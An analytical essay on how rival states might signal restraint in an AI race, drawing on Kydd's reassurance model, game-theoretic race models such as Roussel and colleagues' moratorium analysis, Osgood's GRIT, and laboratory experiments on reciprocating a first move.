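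Sunk costs are losses that a state takes immediately and cannot recover whatever it does later, as when a government scraps a half-built data centre. Patell and Guest think such sacrifices are poorly suited to reassurance because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm. Kydd's payoffs give the same result. Suppose a rival will race unless it is reassured, scrapping the data centre reassures it, and the state that scraps the centre has trust of 0.6 in the rival. A benign state then expects 0.8 from the next round, while a hostile one expects 1.2 from exploiting the rival's new confidence, so the hostile state would accept any loss that the benign one would.

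In Kydd's model, early restraint is a gamble that can distinguish benign states from hostile ones. A benign state benefits if its rival also shows restraint, while a hostile state gives up a chance to exploit that rival. Burning money cannot distinguish them because it offers neither type any benefit in the first round. A government that wants its sacrifice to reveal its intentions should therefore choose one that would benefit it if the rival did the same. A pause in research meets this condition if the government really believes the research is dangerous.

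Installment costs fall due later, again regardless of the state's conduct. Quek's example is a military base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an installment cost. An AI equivalent would be a binding ten-year contract to pay for foreign inspectors at the country's data centres. The payments alone would not reveal whether the state was aggressive, since an aggressive state would also keep paying while it waited for its opportunity. The inspectors' findings might be more useful. If a later government could cancel the contract but kept paying, the rival would also learn something about the officials then in office.

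A reducible cost is one that a state pays in advance but can later recover, depending on how it behaves. Quek gives the example of building bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce a country's losses if it then goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea to provide reassurance. In their proposal, the United States would put valuable assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its promise. The penalty would be material and would not depend on voters or foreign opinion, and they consider this one of the more promising options. However, nobody has much experience with such an arrangement, and the deposit would have to exceed what the state could gain by breaking its word. It would also need a custodian that the depositor could not overpower.

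A government could try to remove the temptation to overwhelm a rival through what Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", under which its AI systems would either lack the capabilities needed to do so or refuse to use them. Current methods cannot reliably make AI systems refuse such requests. A guarantee would also have to hold for later systems, including those that current systems help build.

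All these signals reveal a state's intentions when it sends them, but those intentions can change. In Kydd's model, players keep the same type in both rounds. In practice, an election can replace a benign government with a hostile one, and Patell and Guest note that new power may change the aims of officials who were sincere when they made a promise. If a benign state has a 30% chance of turning hostile before the second round, even a first step that perfectly reveals its intentions leaves trust at only 0.7. If the chance is above 50%, no first step can make restraint worthwhile in a simultaneous second round. Donald Trump's revocation of Joe Biden's order on AI safety gave foreign governments a recent reason to take this problem seriously.

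Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival doubts that AI will bring decisive power. The United States might then only have to make abuse seem unlikely enough that a preventive attack would not be worth the risk. It would not need to prove its good intentions, and several weak signals together might be enough.

### Can a safe step be believable?

Sceptics argue that a state can rarely show good intentions without endangering itself. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds an exception only where offensive and defensive forces are easy to tell apart and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, states of every kind buy defensive forces, so buying them reveals little and only large concessions are informative. AI seems far from meeting Montgomery's conditions, because a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their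 own software can also find flaws in a rival's.

Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". If a state is insecure, any convincing step is too dangerous to take. If exploitation would do the state little harm, the step is unconvincing, because a hostile state could take it too and wait for a better opportunity. A pledge about nuclear launch decisions might be unconvincing because a hostile state could make it with little risk, while a long pause in AI training might be too dangerous to attempt.

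Kydd argues that there is always a first step that can separate benign states from hostile ones. Both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state also gives up the gain from exploiting its rival when it takes the step. A benign state is therefore more willing to take the risk, so there is some level of stakes that it will accept and a hostile state will refuse. In his 2005 book, Kydd held that benign states could cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

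He is right that the objection fails logically, at least when both states move at the same time, because the table above has a workable range at every positive level of trust. But the sceptics have the better case on whether governments can hit that range in practice. At a trust of 0.05, the largest usable step is only 11% bigger than the smallest. Diplomats cannot measure the importance of a concession that finely, and their rivals may measure it differently. When one state goes first and trust is below one quarter, no single step followed by one reply can reveal both types with certainty, though a partly informative exchange may still be possible.

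Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, goes further, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) responded in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, maintained that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. But a state can restrain itself without reliable knowledge of its rival's intentions if it has enough trust for the risk at hand, and a minor measure may not require much. Rosato's conclusion would follow if trust always stayed below the level required, but that is a much stronger claim than that intentions are uncertain.

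Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, accepts that reassurance can work but explains why it is harder than making a threat credible. A state that is willing to fight can often show it without ending up worse off overall, whereas the usual ways of showing good intentions leave even an honest state more exposed. Growing power makes a threat more believable, but it undermines reassurance because a state may be cooperating only until it is strong enough to stop. The rival may also be unable to tell which concern led to a concession. If China slowed the release of AI products because it feared unemployment or unrest, American officials would learn little about how it would treat a military rival. A state making demands has a reason to reveal which issues it cares about most, since it wants concessions on those, but a hostile state trying to appear friendly would rather keep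 this unclear.

### Signals sent through domestic policy

Recent work on trust between rivals suggests that some domestic policies avoid the Goldilocks problem because their results depend less on what the rival does. Cutting missiles is dangerous if the other side keeps its own, but most of the benefits and drawbacks of freeing political prisoners are the same whatever happens abroad. If a hostile government would be less inclined to free them, the release also gives the rival evidence about the government's intentions. Mikhail Gorbachev's release of dissidents helped change American opinion before the main arms treaties.

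Kydd's model can show how much this might help. Suppose that both states face such a choice, and that a share of each state's first-round payoff is what it would be if the rival had shown restraint, whatever the rival does. On that share, a benign state gets 2 for restraint and 1 for racing, while a hostile state gets 1 for restraint and 2 for racing. The smallest step that hostile states will not copy is still 2*t, because they lose as much by holding back as before. But the benign state's risk is lower. At a trust of 0.1, the largest step a benign state will take rises from 0.25 to 0.57 if a quarter of the payoff is independent of the rival. Once half the payoff is independent, there is no upper limit at any level of trust. A benign state would then take the step even if it were sure that its rival was hostile, and it could make a dramatic gesture without calibrating its size.

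A first mover may even reveal its intentions to a rival that is too fearful to respond at first. It accepts that the rival will race in the first round and hopes for cooperation in the second. If half the first-round payoff is independent, this works when the first mover already thinks the rival is at least as likely to be benign as hostile, and when the step is large enough to deter a hostile state from imitating it. Without any independent payoff it cannot work, for the same reason that scrapping a data centre cannot.

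Some AI rules appear to benefit a country whether or not its rival adopts similar ones. A law that requires testing before release, for example, protects the country's own public from faulty systems. A government that accepts heavy costs to enforce such a law also shows that it takes the dangers of AI seriously, and a government with that view has less to gain from winning an AI race alone.

Hostile states also want safe products, so if a testing law benefits them at home as much as it benefits benign states, both kinds of state will adopt it and a rival will learn nothing about their intentions. Rosato's doubts about domestic evidence are especially reasonable where a law covers commercial chatbots but exempts the armed forces. A law that also restricted military AI would reveal more, but how much it disadvantaged the state that passed it would depend heavily on what the rival's armed forces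 did, so it would lose much of the advantage of a domestic signal.

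## Models of states racing to build advanced AI

Kydd's model assumes that some states prefer mutual restraint and others prefer to exploit a rival's restraint. Models of AI races are attempts to derive those preferences from the technology: how far ahead the front-runner is, how much the winner gains and how bad it would be to lose control of the resulting AI.

*Racing to the Precipice*, an influential early model published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, describes competing teams that decide how much safety to give up for speed. Rivalry leads them to skimp on precautions, and knowing too much about each other's progress makes them skimp more. But the model treats a catastrophe as no worse than total defeat by a rival, so it cannot represent a government that would rather lose than risk extinction.

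In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit and ask whether a state could gain from a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

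### A race with four variables

Two states each choose to race or to pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*, so a *C* of 3 means losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

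The other two variables are the capability gap, Δ, and technological uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives it a 73% chance and a gap of 0.2 gives it 88%. Because someone always builds superintelligence in the formulas, σ measures how easily luck can overcome a lead, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

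Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, that is a factor of about 4.5, which raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two are otherwise equal. If the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe but can still win, and when both pause, one of them ends up with superintelligence. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

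The 15% comes from expert surveys. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on this scale. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are around 5%. These figures are estimates of the danger of advanced AI in general, but the model's figure should cover only the extra danger from racing.

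### The thresholds and the four worlds

Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds for *C*, but two of them settle the outcome. Let *P* be the front-runner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The laggard will pause in response to a pause if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*P* − 1.

The front-runner will pause even if the laggard races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

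The paper names four cases, depending on which state's condition holds. If neither holds, both states race (Preemption). If only the laggard's holds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt (Trust). If only the front-runner's holds, the front-runner pauses while the laggard keeps racing (Subversion). If both hold, both states pause (Safe Harmony).

The table applies these formulas to a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1). The entries are values of *C*.

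| Front-runner's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the range of costs that makes a race certain is widest when the front-runner has about a 79% chance of winning, where it extends to a *C* of 3.1. This differs from their statement that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level. A laggard in that position is hard to restrain because the danger in the model depends only on the winner's precautions, so a reckless laggard does no harm if it loses to a careful front-runner.

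Mutual restraint becomes easier when winning matters less. If the loser of an even race keeps 30% of the prize (*W* = 0.7), Trust begins at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage.

### What a first move does in each world

In Safe Harmony, the front-runner pauses out of self-interest and the laggard follows. Neither needs to persuade the other, although a government might still announce its pause to prevent a misunderstanding.

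In Trust, one state can get both to pause by moving first. Suppose the states are level and *C* is 3. Each gets 0.50 if both pause and −0.03 if both race, while a state that pauses alone gets −0.19. Fear of pausing alone can keep both racing. Once either state has visibly paused, its rival gets 0.50 from pausing too and only 0.33 from racing, so it also pauses.

In Subversion, the front-runner should pause even though the laggard will not pause in return. If the front-runner starts with an 88% chance of winning and *C* is 2, pausing alone cuts that chance to 62%. It also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only a victory by the laggard is then dangerous. The front-runner's payoff is 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing.

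In Preemption, it is futile for the front-runner to pause first, because the laggard would race either way. The laggard can get the front-runner to pause by pausing first, if its own pause is binding. Suppose the front-runner has a 73% chance of winning and *C* is 2. If the laggard has irrevocably paused, the front-runner gets 0.73 from pausing too and 0.51 from racing, so it pauses. The laggard then gets 0.27, compared with −0.07 if both race. A mere promise to pause would not be enough, because the laggard would get 0.34 if it could secretly resume while the front-runner held back. Pausing first works only when the states are unequal, because level states in Preemption would each exploit the other's pause.

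### Why other models give different answers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two identical countries, so neither starts ahead. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, whoever wins.

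The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds the shared cost, and a stag hunt otherwise. Suppose winning is worth 8 more than losing, and a careful country has a 25% chance of winning against an accelerating one. Accelerating then brings an expected gain of 2, so mutual caution is stable only if the shared cost is above 2.

In this model, a country never benefits from caution when its rival accelerates, because the shared harm falls on both countries anyway. This rules out Safe Harmony and Subversion in RAND's model. Roussel and colleagues allow both worlds because a careful state in their model may win the race and so prevent the catastrophe. The models differ on whether one country's caution makes the world safer when the other country has none, which depends partly on whether a reckless project endangers everyone even if it finishes second.

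Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest in repeated rounds until AGI arrives. When each country sticks to one strategy, whether caution is stable depends partly on how likely AGI is to arrive in each round. Suppose the expected gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable as long as its payoff per round is at least 0.11 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the payoff has to be at least 1 higher. A government that expects AGI soon therefore has less reason to hold back, unless it also revises its view of the danger.

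Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of those who want to race and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They suppose that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a great power could also destroy the state that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's constitution. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the race a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt.

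The paper's sample payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But in another of the paper's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally fatal, so it builds. It would prefer restraint only if it were over 90% confident that China would refrain.

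The two examples differ in how dangerous it is to race alone. If war and domestic upheaval raised that danger from 10% to 50%, confidence of just over 50% would be enough. The trust dilemma therefore depends on Katzke and Futerman's claim that these added dangers are large. A government that expected to finish its project in secret, or thought nobody would dare attack it, could accept their logic and still race.

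*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds the option of waiting. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait to learn more. Knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, or "enmity", which is always less than 1.

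In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not cut corners on safety. One that is hostile and fairly capable does, because it cannot win otherwise. If it catches up, it no longer needs to cut corners, and the overall danger falls. A front-runner might therefore make the race safer by letting a hostile and capable rival catch up, but more dangerous by letting a milder one do so. However, the model treats catching up as luck, and a laggard might respond differently to a front-runner that slowed down on purpose.

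Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make states more reckless. With enmity at 0.3, both states wait at first if deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy that version at every stage. A first mover that shared its safety research could therefore tempt its rival to deploy sooner, unless the research made the technology much safer. These results are not a forecast, because they always describe the least dangerous equilibrium and exclude governments that think losing would be at least as bad as a shared disaster.

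### Should the front-runner or the laggard begin?

In Gan's model, the front-runner can slow down for a long time without being overtaken if its follower mostly imitates it. The front-runner also has more to lose by pausing alone. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a unilateral pause lowers the chance of winning by 26 percentage points for a front-runner that starts at 88%, and by nine points for a laggard that starts at 12%.

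That means the laggard gives up less by moving first, but its move is also less impressive. A rival might conclude that the laggard expected to lose the race and quit, or that it wanted everyone to slow down so it could catch up. A front-runner's restraint is harder to dismiss as weakness, though a laggard may suspect that its rival is slowing down only because it has a comfortable lead.

In the model, the front-runner always needs a lower *C* than the laggard does to reciprocate a pause, so the laggard's reciprocation is more in doubt. This favours having the front-runner make the opening proposal and the laggard make the first binding commitment. The front-runner might take a limited step that its slack allows, then offer a full pause once the laggard has accepted restrictions it cannot quietly reverse. This order would do no harm in Trust, and in an unequal Preemption it could work where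 an unconditional pause by the front-runner would fail. However, the laggard would have to accept constraints before its stronger rival did, and a proud or frightened government might refuse even if the model's payoffs favoured accepting.

In Subversion, the front-runner needs to change what the laggard expects if it loses. If the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning, *C* is 3 and the laggard believes that the winner will take everything, the laggard races. If the laggard instead believed it would keep 30% of the prize after losing, the cost at which it would match a pause would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, which is below *C*, so it would stop. The front-runner might therefore gain more from a believable promise about how it would use superintelligence than from a longer pause.

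### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest's work on restraint is about such a promise rather than a limit on development. They worry that an adversary might start a preventive war if it expected AI to let the United States "trample" it, meaning threaten its survival.

They give two reasons why the promise is hard to make credible. One is the power-shift problem, which is that a penalty must still restrain the United States if AI makes it much more powerful. Depositing a trillion dollars would be an enormous sacrifice today, but it might look trivial to a government whose AI systems had multiplied its economy.

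The type-shift problem is that American intentions may change after the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary that is certain America's intentions are good now will still attack if the chance of a later change exceeds *c*/*V*, where *c* is its loss from fighting a preventive war and *V* is its loss from being trampled. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks only when that chance is above 30%.

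The same calculation shows how much an adversary's other doubts can help. The adversary may think there is a 50% chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these invented figures give a 12% chance of abuse, well below the limit of 30%.

Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures. Diplomats could repeat the assurances and find out whether other states believe them. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could stop placing weapons derived from AI in its most secretive category of programme, which only a handful of members of Congress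 may know about.

Congress could also require a president to consult it before using force. But an earlier bill defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might need no troops and be over in hours. Congress would have to write a broader definition and tighten the exceptions that allow a president to delay or limit reports of covert action. New rules could also backfire by suggesting that the United States already had the weapons they covered.

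The stronger proposals would penalize abuse or make it physically difficult. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This would avoid a weakness of a cash deposit, which an aggressive government could wait to recover before attacking. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and it would have to be impossible for either side to fool them about who had attacked first. A simpler version would disable a weapon if it entered another country's territory.

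A third mechanism would automatically shut down important American systems, such as military data centres, after a first strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm would be far more dangerous with an automatic shutdown than under the Iran agreement, and an adversary might try to cause one. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and that it is far from obvious it should.

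### When the two capitals see different games

Nobody has measured the variables in these models. Lowering the assumed danger of racing in Roussel and colleagues' even race from 15% to 5% moves the start of Trust from a *C* of 1.6 to 2.9. Raising it to 30% moves the start of Trust to 0.6, but also moves the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to about 21, because the formula also makes a more reckless state faster. A government could defend any of these danger levels and so reach a different conclusion about which situation it is in. Governments can use the formulas to identify which disagreements matter, but not to settle them.

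Governments also act on their beliefs, which may differ between rivals. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share one assessment of the risks and rewards. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective quantity, but argue from open letters, polls and government action that people increasingly perceive it as high. The polls they cite are of Americans, and one of their main examples of government action is the Biden order that Donald Trump later revoked. They offer no comparable evidence about opinion in Beijing. Growing fear of losing control may not make a moratorium more likely, because the expected value of winning may have grown too.

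Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all race, and one puts *C* at 4 while the other puts it at 1. The first would match a pause, but the second would race regardless. If the worried government wrongly assumes that its rival shares its fears, it will pause while the rival keeps racing. By its own estimate, this mistake lowers its payoff only from −0.18 to −0.31, whereas a matched pause would have raised it to 0.50. It should therefore move first if it sees at least a 16% chance that its rival is equally worried. At a *C* of 2, it would need a 33% chance, so a government that fears losing control more can move first with less confidence that its rival agrees.

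## Laboratory experiments on making the first move

Whether a government should restrict itself first depends heavily on how likely its rival is to follow. Models of AI races mostly derive that likelihood from assumptions about payoffs. Psychologists and economists have instead measured how often people follow a first move, by paying them to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can present dozens of people with the same first move and change one feature at a time, which historians cannot do. But the players are usually students, the sums are small, and the rival often follows a preset script.

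### Osgood's rules

Osgood's 1962 book set out GRIT's rules for the state that moves first, and the Clinton St. Quarterly, an American magazine, quoted six of them in 1987. The state should publicly announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to reciprocate in some form. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at first or tension rises elsewhere. The steps should vary in kind and place, from science and culture to disarmament, and the rival should not be able to predict them before they are announced. Osgood also required the policy to be sincere, because he expected allies and enemies to notice soon if it was not.

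Other rules limit the danger. The state keeps its means of retaliation, which for Osgood meant its nuclear deterrent, and takes greater risks only as the rival reciprocates. According to the Belfer Center, the state can take a bigger step if the rival responds comparably and can reverse what it has done if the rival doesn't respond. It still has to decide how long to persist before reversing.

Osgood has the state invite reciprocation without demanding it. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, held that an initiative is genuine only if the state does not demand reciprocal action before or after it. By that standard, Khrushchev's conditional test moratorium was not a genuine initiative. GRIT makes the small steps unconditional and only the larger ones conditional.

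A government applying the plan to AI might begin by announcing that it intends to slow the race. It could promise to publish its incident reports in March, share a method for testing dangerous models in June and bar AI from nuclear launch decisions in September. It would do all three on schedule even if the rival did nothing, but would cap training runs only after the rival had taken its own steps.

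Small steps make such persistence easier to bear. Suppose a state loses 1 point per round if it pauses fully while its rival keeps racing, and a tenth of that for each small step. If it takes one unanswered step per round for ten rounds and each step lasts only one round, it loses 1 point in total. If every step stays in force, the loss grows each round and totals 5.5 points.

### What tit-for-tat cannot do

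The main alternative to GRIT in these experiments is tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other player's previous move. A tit-for-tat player rewards restraint, punishes racing and takes little risk. In a new relationship, the player usually starts by cooperating. But if two states are already racing and both follow the rule, they will race forever, because each will keep copying the other.

A single friendly move does not bring two racing states to mutual restraint if both play tit-for-tat. Suppose both are benign and one restrains itself for a round. The other races, because it copies its rival's previous move. In the next round it copies the restraint while the first state copies the racing, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other. Each gets −1 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 0, the same as racing all the time.

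To escape, the first state has to restrain itself twice in a row, and both moves break tit-for-tat. It then loses 1 in the opening round and gets 2 in every later round. Under GRIT, the state takes the second step even if its rival did not respond to the first.

Tit-for-tat works well when the players have no history of conflict. Keiffer and Deutsch recruited 192 people from Teachers College in New York and from the actors' union for *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, a 1960s report for the US Office of Naval Research. Each person played 30 rounds against each of three scripts, which they believed were people. One script always cooperated, one never did, and one played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the player. In most of the six versions of the game, players cooperated more with tit-for-tat than with either of the other scripts.

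Players often took advantage of the script that always cooperated. In five of the six versions, players who expected their opponent to cooperate were most likely to compete when that opponent was this script. The sixth version displayed the payoffs in a way that led people to start out cooperating, and the script's constant cooperation strengthened that habit. Keiffer and Deutsch thought the copying script did better in the other five because it gave players more information, by rewarding cooperation and punishing competition.

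These comparisons rest on only six players or teams per condition. People's experience with one opponent affected how they treated the next, so Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only each player's first 30 rounds. A state that moves first has the same problem if its rival remembers earlier disputes, but it cannot exclude those disputes as the researchers excluded later rounds.

### GRIT against its alternatives

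Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested Osgood's plan in a series of experiments. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 individuals and 32 groups play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four scripted strategies. The GRIT strategy stated a general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. Of the others, one made announcements to deceive, one played tit-for-tat in silence, and one cooperated half the time.

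GRIT drew the most cooperation from both individuals and groups. In the last ten rounds, all four scripts cooperated every time without announcing it, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. Steady cooperation may have led the other players to cooperate as much as those who had faced GRIT, or GRIT's effect may have faded once the announcements stopped. The first explanation suggests that a government could rely on patience instead of announcements, and the second that it must keep making them.

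*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) tested conditions closer to those of a rivalry with a history. The 87 players spent the first ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time. For the next ten, the opponent switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. The researchers had classified the players as cooperators or competitors, which roughly correspond to benign and hostile states, and both kinds responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

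Constant cooperation failed even though it was more generous to players than GRIT. After ten rounds of mixed behaviour, an opponent that suddenly turned kind without explanation did not persuade them. Likewise, a government that quietly slowed its largest AI training runs might get no response from a rival that had watched it race for years.

Competitors responded to GRIT even though they saw people in general as more competitive and untruthful than cooperators did. This is encouraging for a first mover that suspects its rival is hostile. But GRIT may not have changed what the competitors wanted, because a selfish player can also gain from continued cooperation in a repeated game.

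In both of these experiments, GRIT differed from tit-for-tat in its messages as well as its moves. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, tested the two separately. He told 80 players that the game represented an arms race and gave them six options instead of an all-or-nothing choice between two. Their simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Communication also made players less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent.

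However, players exploited the GRIT opponent more often than the tit-for-tat one, and Betz thought the strategy might need changing to prevent this. An obvious change would be to answer exploitation with tit-for-tat. In a 1995 experiment with a six-choice game, 120 people faced either ordinary GRIT or a combination of GRIT and tit-for-tat, with varying amounts of communication. The combination had no advantage over ordinary GRIT, perhaps because GRIT already allows some retaliation. The problem Betz identified remains unsolved by this result.

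A state can tolerate more exploitation when it loses less each time. The thresholds for a single first move apply here too, so a benign state needs its rival to reciprocate more than a third of its steps, or more than two thirds if it loses 4 instead of 1 each time it is exploited. A strategy that draws more cooperation but also more exploitation than tit-for-tat could therefore be better for incident reporting and worse for a pause in training.

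### When the rival sees the first move

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses first, and the other sees that choice before responding. The first move resembles a unilateral initiative, and researchers can count how often people reciprocate.

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) ran the game repeatedly in Britain and the United States with varying payoffs. The first player's choice affected cooperation more than anything else they studied. They took this as evidence that people who cooperate are mostly reciprocating rather than being unconditionally generous. But second players reciprocated less often when it cost them more, and cooperation declined as the game went on. If governments behave similarly, a rival is least likely to match a restriction when it could gain most by racing past the state that adopted it.

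*The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) measured how much the order of moves affects cooperation. At a laboratory in Valencia, 540 participants each played 50 repeated games, some choosing simultaneously and others in turn. After every round, the game continued with a known probability of either 50% or 75%, which served as a discount factor. Each player got 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the version, if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12.

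In the theory of repeated games, lasting cooperation requires the same minimum discount factor whether players move at the same time or in turn. With these payoffs, that minimum is 0.72 when cooperation pays 32, 0.40 when cooperation pays 40 and 0.08 when cooperation pays 48. Selfish players could therefore sustain cooperation in every version except the one that paid 32 and had a 50% chance of continuing. Taking turns changes only the uncertainty about the other player's move. It removes this uncertainty for the second player and reduces it for a first player who understands that the second player has none.

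Moving in turn raised the cooperation rate by 38 to 41 percentage points in three of the six versions, where the incentives to cooperate were moderate. It made no significant difference in the other three, which included those with the weakest and strongest incentives. Ghidoni and Suetens note that in earlier single-round experiments, the effect of moving in turn depended on the payoffs and on who was playing. The expectation of future dealings seems to matter, as Schelling thought it would between the superpowers.

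Second players returned cooperation 43.9% of the time in the version with the weakest incentives and up to 95.4% of the time in the others. They rarely cooperated if the first player had defected. In the version with the weakest incentives, a purely selfish second player would never have reciprocated. But the 43.9% rate was still slightly below the 48% needed for cooperating first to be profitable, assuming reciprocators keep cooperating and everyone else keeps defecting. Cooperating first lost money in four of the six groups that played that version, and first players in those groups hardly ever tried it.

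Averages also hide large differences between people. In the version with the weakest incentives, a few participants accounted for most of the reciprocation. Where the incentives were stronger, a few accounted for most of the exploitation, even though it cost them money in the long run. A 60% rate of reciprocation across many players might mean that six in ten always reciprocate and the rest never do. A government with one important rival needs to know which kind of player it faces, and it cannot learn this from the average.

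People who reciprocate are also not necessarily good first movers. In the version with the weakest incentives, 18 participants returned cooperation more than half the time, but when moving first, 14 of them cooperated less often than would have maximised their own earnings. If two governments behaved this way, each could be ready to match the other's restriction, but neither would adopt one first.

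The participants also had a lot of practice. Ghidoni and Suetens took their main results from the last 20 of the 50 games, and the benefit of moving in turn appeared only after participants had learned from earlier games. In the version where selfish players could not sustain cooperation, people cooperated fairly often at first and then almost stopped. Governments deciding whether to match a first restriction on AI will have had no such practice, so their first responses could be more cooperative than those in the later games, or much more confused.

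### A test of Kydd's model

In Kydd's model, the right opening step is one that benign states will risk and hostile states will refuse. To test this, researchers have to control which players are benign, so Yoder and Haynes used the payoffs to make each player benign or hostile. Their 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations from 321 players, almost all of them undergraduates at Purdue University.

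In each game, two randomly paired players each learned their own type and the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They then played Kydd's two rounds. The second round paid each player between nothing and $1, and the first-round payoffs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as large. Between rounds, each player guessed the other's type and stated their confidence in the guess. A correct guess earned 50 cents.

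The players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made under 60% of all cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, about half of all players were benign. A cooperative move at the lowest stakes was then very weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes it was strong evidence, since benign players must have been about five times as likely as hostile ones to make it.

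But benign players also cooperated less often once the stakes were high enough. Their cooperation held roughly steady up to stakes of 0.6 and then fell, whereas hostile players' cooperation fell sharply between 0.2 and 0.4. Two benign players were therefore most likely to cooperate with each other in the second round after intermediate stakes, where the first move was both fairly informative and fairly frequent. This supports Kydd's advice to choose a step that is neither trivial nor frightening.

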